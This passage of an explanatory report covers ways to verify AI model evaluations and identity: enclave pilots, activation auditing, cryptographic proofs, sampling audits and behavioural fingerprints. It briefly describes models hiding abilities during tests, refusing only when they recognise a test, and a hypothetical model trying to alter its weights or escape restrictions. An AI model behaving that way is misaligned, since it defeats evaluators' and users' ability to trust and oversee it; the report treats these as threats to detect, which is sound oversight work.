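### Google's part in checking its own machine

Google also supplied the enclave's operating system, Confidential Space. Google publishes the source code and the expected digests, and outsiders have validated the build process. But that process uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the source and get an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the machine was running a version Google had published, but could not independently confirm that this version was built from the published source.

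Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The company was therefore the model's developer, the host of the machine and the verifier. If it had been dishonest, it could have given a false verdict without the chip manufacturer's help.

The pilot's secrets were real, but on these points the rehearsal was stronger:

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret |
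| Questions | Five public rows | Two private sets |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the enclave | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code open to both sides | All of it | Part of it |

The lack of outside verification should be the easiest of these gaps to close. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues point out that anyone the parties trust can run a verification service. AVERI could appoint a security firm to run the service, or eventually run it itself. Trask and colleagues say they will return to these weaknesses in future work.

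They also suggest that enclaves could one day help test models with dangerous hacking skills. They speculate that if such a model tried to change its own weights or escape its restrictions, the digest would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. The measurements they describe would not be enough for this, because the enclave takes them as it loads each layer of software. To detect a later change, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself while the model was running, using software the model could not alter.

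### How the pilot would serve Model K's hospital

If Model K's developer and evaluator had used exactly the pilot's procedure, the hospital would have received the most help with testing. The developer could not have trained on questions that no model had ever processed. If the enclave had kept the questions secret, MLCommons could also have reused them.

The score would still depend on the evaluator's grading. A diagram in the paper shows only overall results leaving the enclave, but in the pilot AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Attestation could therefore support the answers but not the staff's judgements. The hospital would also want details the paper leaves out, such as the number of questions and the sampling settings. The benchmark's version is unclear, because the introduction gives it as 1.0 but the description of the test refers to the hazards and criteria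 of version 1.4.

The pilot's evidence about which model was loaded is weaker. The signed report covers the enclave's software, but the weights arrived separately. Software in an enclave can compute and sign a digest of the weights, as in the Attestable Audits design, but Trask and colleagues describe neither a published digest nor a comparison of the enclave's answers with those from the public Gemini service. AVERI would know that the answers came from a model Google had loaded, but would have to trust Google that it was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

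Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from tuning a special version of the model to answer them. The developer could still cheat by supplying a version that is more cautious about everything, since it knows that a safety test is coming and roughly which dangers the test will cover.

The pilot did not test the reporting of results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the partners published their method but no score for the model, which may be reasonable for a first trial of the system. A developer's interests conflict most with an evaluator's when the evaluator wants to publish a bad result, and PySyft cannot make anyone publish. The two sides choose in advance who will receive the result, and a separate contract could forbid the recipient from sharing it.

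The pilot also does not cover delivery. The procedure ends when the enclave shuts down, and nothing in it verifies that the service Google's customers use runs the tested model. To verify this, Google would have to serve customers from enclaves too, so that customers could match digests as in Imamura's scheme.

The hospital should also consider that everyone who reports that the pilot worked belongs to an organisation that took part in it. Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation and 9 list OpenMined, including Trask, who lists both. The other seven come from AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also thanks Google for early funding of PySyft and lists AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, among the people who guided the software's development.

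These ties are a reason to discount the claim of success somewhat. They also make the paper's admissions more believable, since the authors had little to gain by reporting that they could not inspect all the code or that Google had verified its own machine. NIST, the US standards agency, may provide more evidence. It plans to run evaluations with PySyft and use what it learns to develop voluntary standards, but it will be working with OpenMined, so its evaluations will not be fully independent.

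### From one chip to a large model

The Gemini pilot ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, and call this their next milestone.

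They see people's time as a bigger obstacle than computing power, because legal agreements and code review took the most effort in both trials. Standard contracts and test code would help, since the parties could approve them once and reuse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

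### Reading a model's internal signals in an enclave

The Gemini evaluators saw only the model's answers. Pour Demain has designed a system that would also show evaluators some of what happens inside a model while its weights stay in the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design and a trial of it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting and supplied the platform for the trial.

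An evaluator using the system could record the model's activations, and change them to see how the answer changed. In models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, called experts, the evaluator could see which experts handled each piece. The evaluator could also measure how strongly each part of a question influenced the answer.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, presents a similar design and explains what such access is for. A model's answers alone may not reveal that it is hiding an ability during a test, or that it has kept dangerous knowledge its developer tried to remove. If Model K refused harmful requests only when it recognised a test, its activations might differ between test questions and ordinary ones, even though its refusals looked normal.

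The signals can also give away trade secrets. A model with 80 layers that each produce 8,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) would generate 128 million numbers for a 200-token answer, and their arrangement would reveal the number and size of the layers. Both designs therefore control what leaves the enclave. For example, an evaluator might be allowed to take away a score for how strongly the model recognised a test, but not the activations used to calculate it. The abstract also describes three ways to run the system, which divide trust differently between the parties.

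With an enclave, the evaluator would also not have to trust the developer about which model produced the signals. If the recording software is public and the enclave attests to it, the evaluator can check that the signals and the answers come from the same loaded weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma make the stronger claim that auditors would know they were testing "the correct weights", but this is true only if the auditor has a digest of the correct weights from a source it trusts.

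Pour Demain tried the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 chips and vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AISI that records activations. The machine was much larger than the one used in the Gemini pilot, but GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial put no developer's secrets at risk. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain also demonstrated its controls on outgoing data, but the only results they give are for speed.

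They report a slowdown from the enclave of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1. In their table, the 33.4% figure is labeled GLM-5.1, but the 38.3% figure is for a run with no model listed. Both are far above the 5% to 7% they consider normal for an enclave serving customers.

The difference comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. To produce one token, a GPU carries out hundreds of operations, and the processor would otherwise have to send an instruction for each. Serving software avoids this by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens runs a small piece of code at each layer to copy out the activations, and a replay would skip that code, so the software has to turn replay off and send every instruction separately. In an enclave, the link between processor and GPU is encrypted, so each extra instruction takes longer to send.

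To check this explanation, the team also turned replay off without using vllm-lens:

| Setting | Time without enclave | Time in enclave | Slowdown from enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay off, vllm-lens recording | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning replay off alone raised the slowdown to 33%, so recording the activations adds only a few points. Tinfoil sells enclaves and has an interest in showing that they are practical, but this comparison supports its explanation, and the 33% figure is unflattering to its product.

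The percentages understate the slowdown an evaluator would notice, because each compares two runs in the same mode. Turning replay off more than triples the time even without an enclave. Recording activations inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as an ordinary run outside it. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning replay off only for the layers the evaluator wants to examine, but nobody had yet built this into vllm-lens. Without this change, a set of questions that takes an ordinary server ten hours would take about two days, half of the four days SecureBio had with Astra.

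## Cryptographic commitments and proofs about a hidden model

A hospital that relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever holds the machine. A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either. The developer runs Model K on any computer and produces a file that anyone can check mathematically without seeing the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model in an enclave.

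### Fixing the weights without showing them

A proof about a secret file starts with a commitment, a published value that fixes the file without revealing it. The developer can make a simple commitment by appending a secret random number to the weights and publishing a digest of the result. The commitment is *hiding* if the published value reveals nothing about the file, and *binding* if the developer cannot later find a different file that matches it. The random number helps with hiding because, without it, anyone who suspected that Model K was an unmodified copy of a public model could hash the public file and compare the digests.

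A commitment takes little computation and has some use by itself. If the developer publishes it before the evaluator sends the test questions, the developer cannot tune the model to the questions and then present the tuned file as the original. Like a plain digest, though, a commitment does not show which file is producing the answers.

Proof systems need commitments that let the developer reveal only part of the committed data. A common kind uses a Merkle tree. The developer splits the data into pieces and computes a digest of each. It then computes a digest of each pair of digests, repeats this until one digest is left, and publishes that one. To reveal one piece, the developer hands over that piece and the digests needed to recompute the published digest, which number about 30 for a billion pieces.

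### Proving a computation with secret inputs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For Model K, the statement might be that the prover holds weights matching a given commitment, and that running them on a given question produces a given answer.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the developer first rewrites the model's computation as whole-number arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic consists of very long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets someone verify one without adding it up.

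For example, suppose the developer claims that the four values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y, where x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 15. The true total is 14. The checker asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is really 5 + 4x. The values of that formula at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 14, so the developer has to send a false one, such as 5 + 5x. The checker then picks a random value of x, say 7, and the developer must defend its formula's value there, 40, when the true value is 33. The two formulas agree only at x = 0, so a checker who picks from a vast range of numbers will almost certainly leave the developer defending another false claim.

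The next round treats y the same way. After that, the checker needs only one value of g to expose the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the final value depends on the secret weights, and the commitment prevents the developer from making it up. A zero-knowledge system also masks the numbers the two sides exchange. The developer can usually derive the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, which lets anyone check the finished proof later.

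### From a test score to a later answer

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave what they call the first end-to-end demonstration of this approach for evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short proof that a checker can verify quickly and without any exchange of messages. Applied to Model K, their procedure would go as follows:

1. The developer publishes H(W), a hash that fixes the weights W.
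2. For each test question x, it publishes the model's answer f(x) and a proof that weights with the hash H(W) produced it.
3. It combines these into a claim that the model with the hash H(W) refused 98% of the requests.
4. When the hospital later asks its own question, the developer supplies a proof for that answer too, and the hospital checks that H(W) is the same.

The developer can publish the proofs as a bundle or compress them into a single proof of the score. With a bundle, readers can look for problems the test did not target, such as a face recognition model that works best on white and male faces. But the bundle exposes every answer. If Model K refused 98% of 1,000 harmful requests, the developer would publish 20 harmful answers. A single proof hides the answers, but it requires more computing, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

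South and colleagues tried the method on small models, including classifiers of handwritten digits and the language model nanoGPT. For a simple digit classifier, the bundle for the whole test set was less than 100 megabytes. Language models were harder because each generated token needed its own proof, though the developer could compute these in parallel.

They also suggest that, to avoid waiting for proofs, the service could answer at once and send the proof later, or produce a proof only when a customer challenges an answer. A valid proof covers only the challenged answer, but random challenges can deter wider cheating. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of the hospital's answers, and that model's answers could not pass as Model K's, 50 random challenges would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

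These proofs do not keep the evaluator's questions secret, because the developer has to run the model on them. Having the developer commit to the weights before seeing the questions protects one round of testing, but the evaluator needs new questions for the next version. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a valid proof about a known test set may not predict how a model will behave on new data.

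The hospital also has to check exactly what a proof covers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell scores from a reward model, which rates other models' answers. The researchers changed details of the service around an ordinary proof of a model's computation in six ways, and the proof stayed valid each time. Their own system rejected all the substitutions they tested because it ties each score to the request, the committed weights and the numerical settings. For Model K, the proved statement, like an enclave's certificate, would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights.

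The system was still practical for audits with those checks added. For private reward models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights, producing the evidence for a score took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took an auditor 2 to 5 seconds.

### Costs and model sizes since 2024

Proofs take a lot of computing because they have to account for every intermediate number in the computation. They also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips get much of their speed from approximate arithmetic on low-precision numbers.

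The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment, according to *DiFR* (2025). *DiFR* also reports that a 2025 compiler by Chen and colleagues needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model. It repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token. Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that prove the whole answer at once.

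Two systems published in November 2026 handle larger models. One is FlashProve, a research prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The other is the work of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, whose system has the same name as the paper. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds a figure for VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model as FlashProve. These times convert to the following speeds:

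| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 |
| Chen and colleagues' compiler (2025) | 7 billion | 0.0004 |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 0.02 |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 110 |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, since the systems use different hardware, security levels and input lengths. FlashProve's model also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Even so, in under three years proofs have advanced from small research models to Llama 4 Maverick, a commercial-scale model.

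FlashProve makes it practical to prove every answer in a test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that a 24-thread processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. At these speeds, a test of 1,000 such requests would take about two and a half hours to prove on one H100 chip and nearly five hours to check. Proving every answer in a commercial service would be much harder to justify, because FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving.

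FlashProve also proves a narrower claim than "Model K wrote this reply". By default, each proof checks a single token, which must be the one the model rated most likely. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, neither setting checks random sampling or detects when someone has cut a reply short.

The proved model is also a whole-number version of the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched this version's top choice at every token. This doesn't show that a different model wrote them, because if the two versions had a 7% chance of disagreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. But a developer who wanted exact proofs for customers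 would have to serve them the whole-number version, and the hospital would need an evaluation of that version.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only on models that use a few specialised parts for each token, and does not hide the model's internal structure. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. The prototype ran on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, so it has not yet protected a secret model.

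*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from services that keep their ordinary arithmetic, random sampling and hidden system prompts. That would remove the need for a special version of the model. But Song works alone, says that part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open, and used public weights to test the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters.

### Proofs that would leak the weights

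A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random sampling and where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-weight model took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. However, Sable's proofs reveal some values from inside the computation. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs, and therefore recommends using Sable in its current form only for models whose weights are already public.

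For Model K, a test of 1,000 questions would stay well below the threshold of 20,000 answers. But if the hospital asked for proof of 500 answers a day, it would reach the threshold in 40 days, and several customers could reach it sooner by pooling their proofs. The developer therefore could not rely on a limit per customer.

Solberg plans to fix this by adding a second, zero-knowledge proof that a checker would have accepted the first one. Customers would see only the second proof. He has built parts of the system, including the part that proves the hash calculations, but not all of it.

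### Rechecking a sample of the developer's results

An auditor may not need a proof for every answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies tests in which the model's owner runs most of the evaluations and the auditor repeats only a few. In the simplest version, the auditor chooses the questions and the owner reports a result for each. The auditor checks that the results add up to the claimed score, then repeats a random sample of the evaluations.

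The work depends on the gap g between errors the auditor will accept and errors it must catch. The owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g, so halving the gap quadruples the owner's work but only doubles the auditor's.

Suppose the developer claims that Model K answers 70% of medical questions correctly, and an auditor wants to reject that claim if the true figure is at most 65%. The gap g is 0.05, so 1/g is 20 and 1/g² is 400, but a reliable test needs some multiple of each. Say the developer reports results for 10,000 questions, and the auditor requires at least 69% of the answers to be correct.

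If the true figure is 65%, the model will almost certainly get less than 66% of these questions right. To report 69%, the developer would have to falsify at least 3% of the results. An auditor who repeats 100 questions at random has at most a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing every false result. Allowing for an unusually lucky set of questions, a false claim has less than a 7% chance of passing, while an honest claim has about a 98% chance. An auditor working alone would need roughly 1,200 evaluations for similar reliability.

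The auditor still has to collect the questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that, with real-world data and scores not close to 0% or 100%, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples no matter how much the owner helps. The method therefore saves the most when grading answers costs more than collecting questions, for example when doctors have to judge each answer. If a program generates the questions from a shared random seed, the auditor can create just the ones it rechecks, but the score then measures the model's performance on artificial questions.

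Disagreement between graders can quickly use up the savings. If the auditor and developer give completely opposite grades to 2% of answers and agree on the rest, the usable gap shrinks by twice that amount, from 0.05 to 0.01, and both sides need about 25 times as many evaluations. At 2.5% disagreement, the usable gap is zero and the guarantee disappears. Such disagreement could easily occur in a refusal test, where graders may differ over an answer that begins with a refusal and then helps.

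Couteau and colleagues also assume that the auditor can query the same, unchanged model. When the weights are withheld, the developer could cheat by using a better model for the rechecks. Adding commitments to their method would address this. The developer would commit to the weights and submit all 10,000 results before learning which 100 the auditor had picked, then provide zero-knowledge proofs for those 100. At FlashProve's speed, and with 1,024 tokens per question, the 100 proofs would take about 16 minutes on one chip, compared with 26 hours for all 10,000.

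### Committing now and revealing later

A less demanding proposal delays verification until the weights are harmless to release. The developer would publish a digest of each version it deploys and record the evaluation inside an enclave. It would also place a copy of the deployed system in escrow with a third party, under agreed conditions that might allow release once public models are at least as capable in every danger area the developer tracks. Anyone could then compare the released copy with the published digest and rerun the evaluation.

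Escrow stops the developer from claiming years later that it lost the file, but it adds another place where someone could steal the weights. Reruns would also need software that gives the same answers each time.

Until the release, the hospital's only protection is the threat that a lie will be exposed. Suppose a false evaluation is worth $1 million to the developer today, exposure would cost it $5 million, and there is a 50% chance that the release ever happens. If the developer discounts future losses by 20% a year, exposure after five years has an expected cost of about $1 million, roughly equal to the gain. After two years, the expected cost would be about $1.7 million, more than the developer gains by lying. A company that expects to be sold or bankrupt before the release has even less to fear, as do managers who plan to leave.

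The release schedule therefore needs conditions that the developer cannot postpone alone. Even then, the released file would show only which weights the developer had committed to and how they perform. To check whether the answers it received came from those weights, the hospital would need to have kept its questions, the answers and the settings used. The developer could still dispute those records unless it had signed them at the time.

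## Recognising a model by its answers

A hospital whose supplier offers no digests, enclaves or proofs can still send questions to the service and study the answers. For example, models repeatedly asked for a random number between 1 and 100 pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical profile of a model's answers that can be used to recognise the model later. An outsider can measure it directly, without relying on the backend labels that providers supply.

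### Comparing a stored profile with a live service

The procedure resembles the fingerprint check on a phone:

1. Put a set of questions to a trusted copy of the model many times and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Later, put the same questions to the service under suspicion.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Accept the claimed identity if the distance is no greater than a threshold chosen in advance.

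A false acceptance occurs when the check accepts a different model, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects the genuine one. A stricter threshold causes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. The equal error rate is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is convenient for comparing methods, but an auditor may prefer another threshold if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other.

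Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test of whether two batches of answers come from the same distribution. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. The answers from 11 endpoints differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The reference batch can also come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, so the test does not require a copy of the weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on third-party services, cautions that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts sampled.

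### Fingerprints from single words

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) limited each answer to one word. He wrote ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a city or a favourite colour, each in four languages, for 40 combinations he calls probe cells. He tested 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many hosts, and usually sampled each cell 30 times. The whole survey cost about $34.

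When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57. Answers this skewed make it possible to tell models apart with few samples.

Bruckner measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of answer frequencies P and Q, let M be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

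where p, q and m are the frequencies of an answer in P, Q and M, and each sum runs over all answers. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when the two models never give the same answer. If one model always says 47, and another says 47 half the time and 42 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The distance between two models is the average over the probe cells.

The median distance was 0.463 between different models and 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. The second figure is above zero because a small sample never reproduces a model's true frequencies exactly. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *DistDNA* that, for a related measure, this noise increases the expected squared distance, and that doubling the number of answers per question in both samples halves the increase.

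More probe cells reduced the errors, but with diminishing returns. At 15 answers per cell, the equal error rates were:

| Probe cells | One-word answers | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These rates come from favourable conditions. Bruckner estimated false rejections by comparing two halves of the same collection of answers, so the estimate leaves out any later drift in the model. The impostors were other models on his list, so the results do not measure how often the test would catch a lightly retrained version of the claimed model. He also excluded models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, such as OpenAI's o-series.

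Changing the host makes recognition harder. For 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, the median distance was 0.227. GPT-4 served by Microsoft's Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 served by OpenAI. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. The other 95% of different-model pairs were also beyond that point, so Bruckner overstates the result in describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. As a rough estimate, if all the hosts' claims were true, a threshold that accepted 5% of impostors would reject 29% of genuine pairs.

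### The four mismatches in *Forty Questions*

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a villain". He then found which of 94 stored profiles made the observed answers most likely, rather than measuring a distance. He adds 0.1 to every count so that unseen answers do not get zero probability. Unusual answers carry most of the information. Suppose one model said "petrichor" four times out of eight, another never did, and the method counts 20 possible answers. Their estimated probabilities of saying it are 4.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 41 to 1. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

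He then tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 models with public weights. At 92 of them, the closest profile was that of the claimed model. The other four were:

| Claimed model | Closest profile | Rank of claimed model among 94 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Gemma 4 served under the wrong name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | K2.5 with reasoning turned off |
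| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

Several pieces of evidence together make a strong case that the Maverick endpoint was serving Gemma 4. When Parikh asked the model its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. The endpoint also billed him for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three messages. Gemma 4's usual hosts bill for the same numbers of tokens, whereas Maverick's bill for 15, 40 and 21. These counts help to identify a model because models split text into tokens differently. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) warns that different models can match on short prompts by coincidence, so the three counts would be weaker evidence on their own. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick and did not address the counts. OpenRouter reproduced them, and within days it no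 longer listed the endpoint.

The Kimi case shows that turning reasoning off can make it look as if a host has substituted another model. When Parikh turned it off, three other hosts of Kimi K2.5 also matched Kimi K2. The answers still do not rule out that the suspect endpoint was serving the older K2. Mistral runs the Mistral endpoint itself, and may have pointed the old model name to a newer release or added a short hidden prompt. The DeepSeek result was a near miss, and its closest match changed to Grok 4.5 on later runs.

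A second test compared each of the 92 matched endpoints with other hosts of the same model, and 18 gave detectably different answers, so the matches do not show that every host served an identical system. Parikh's method also always picks the closest stored profile, so it would misidentify a model outside the list as one on it.

### When half the alarms are false

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 run a substitute model. The auditor's test flags 99% of the substitutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 substitutes and 9.9 of the 990 others, so half of its alarms are false even though it classifies 99% of endpoints correctly.

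The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common substitution is:

| Endpoints with a substitute | 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 92.7% detection, 7.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 92% | 59% |
| 45% | 99% | 91% |

The last column uses Bruckner's best equal error rate. The true rate of substitution varies between markets. Parikh found one clear case among 96 endpoints, or about 1%. Xi cites an audit in which 45.83% of fingerprint checks failed on third-party services that claimed to offer official models. Some of those failures may have had causes other than substitution, but an alarm about such a service still deserves more weight than one about an established host.

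In the 1,000-endpoint example, a pass is much more reliable than an alarm. The test passes about 980 endpoints, and on average only 0.1 of them runs a substitute.

Retesting the flagged endpoints would help if the false alarms were due to chance. A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 9.8 of the 9.9 substitutes and only 0.1 of the 9.9 honest endpoints. But if an honest endpoint failed because its host had added a system prompt, it would probably fail again.

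### Honest providers that fail the test

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied such false alarms in coding agents, programs that use a model to read, edit and run software. An agent's provider may legitimately turn reasoning on or off, change the system prompt or adjust the sampling settings. The researchers served the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations and tried six published identity tests on it. Every test wrongly flagged an honest service in at least one configuration. Three of them, including the test by Gao and colleagues, rejected every honest service that had turned reasoning off.

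When Lu and colleagues compared services against a single reference configuration, using only evidence from the agents' work, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of tasks. A larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including one caused by a permitted setting.

Loosening the threshold doesn't solve this, because legitimate changes can alter answers more than a change of weights does. On the researchers' standardised scale, three permitted configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default. Three altered copies of the model were 1.7 to 3.1 units away, including one edited to stop it refusing requests. A tolerance wide enough for the permitted configurations would have missed all three copies. Hu and colleagues found a similar overlap when they changed only the temperature. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted a model's answers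 further, on average, than the distance between two models of the same family.

Lu and colleagues propose listing the permitted configurations in advance and collecting reference answers for each. For every configuration g on the list, the auditor calculates a p-value, p(g), which is the probability of evidence at least this unusual if the genuine model were running in that configuration. The auditor rejects the claim only if

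max p(g) ≤ 0.05

which means that no listed configuration plausibly explains the evidence. An honest service is running one of them, and its p-value falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. The chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 5%, however many answers the auditor collects.

A single configuration has to explain all the evidence. Otherwise a quantised copy might pass because its coding style fits one permitted configuration and its answers to direct questions fit another. In all 18 sets of experiments, the method's false accusation rate was statistically consistent with the 5% limit. With a threshold that falsely accused 1% of honest services, it caught 97% of substitutes on average. The hardest substitutes to catch were blends of the claimed model with a closely related model.

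The method checks only which model is running, and some configurations it accepts as honest may be less safe. If Model K's supplier may change the system prompt freely, the service could pass every identity check while refusing fewer harmful requests. For the hospital, the list of accepted configurations should include only those in which the evaluator measured the refusal rate. A short list also makes the check stricter, because a substitute model has fewer configurations it could match.

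### A signature in the token probabilities

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, identify models from the probabilities behind each word. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines the token's probability. In nearly all current models, the last steps produce these scores as follows:

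scores = W(γ ⊙ x + β)

Here x is a list of internal numbers that the model has rescaled to a length of 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item, and γ, β and the matrix W are learned in training and then fixed. Applying them stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's ellipse. Every set of scores the model produces lies on or extremely close to this ellipsoid.

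With only two internal numbers, the sphere is a circle. If a model stretches it threefold in one direction, every output (a, b) satisfies (a/3)² + b² = 1, so the model could output (3, 0) but not (2, 0). A real model's ellipse has thousands of dimensions, so a different model's output is extremely unlikely to land on it by accident. Someone who knows W, γ and β can take the log-probabilities from a single token, reverse the steps and check that the result has length 1. In tests on four public models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other.

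A developer could deposit these final-layer numbers with a trusted third party and keep the rest of the weights secret. The evaluator would save log-probabilities from its test of Model K, the hospital would save some from its service, and the third party would check both against the same ellipse. Without the numbers, a forger would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. Calculating the larger model's ellipse from those outputs would take thousands of years by known methods. They stress that this is not a cryptographic guarantee, because nobody has ruled out a faster method.

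The hospital probably could not use the scheme, because most providers do not reveal log-probabilities. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, for a handful of models and only through workarounds. The signature would also miss some changes that matter to the hospital. Quantisation usually does not change the final layer, so a compressed copy would still match. A service with a new system prompt or without its filters would also match.

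### Storing a profile of Model K

All these comparisons need a trusted reference. With public weights, anyone can run the published file and record its answers. For closed models, Lu and colleagues took their reference from the developer's own endpoint or a commercial gateway. A hospital that buys Model K from a reseller could compare the reseller's answers with the developer's, but it would not learn whether the developer still serves the system that the evaluator tested.

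Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who tests a model before release and later has to recognise it in public use. The auditor keeps no copy of the model, so it must record the model's profile during the test. For Model K, the evaluator would ask the fingerprint questions in the same attested session as the refusal test, many times each and in every configuration the report covers. It would store the answers and publish a digest of them with the report. Xi recommends that auditors do the same with their conclusions before the truth is known. The evaluator should keep the questions private, because a provider who knows them can make them less effective.

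The stored profile would be useful even if the report named the wrong model. If the developer loaded the cautious variant and called it the March release, the profile would describe the cautious variant, and a later check could reveal that the hospital was being served a different model. Attestation would strengthen the comparison by showing that the same weights produced the answers to both the fingerprint questions and the refusal test.

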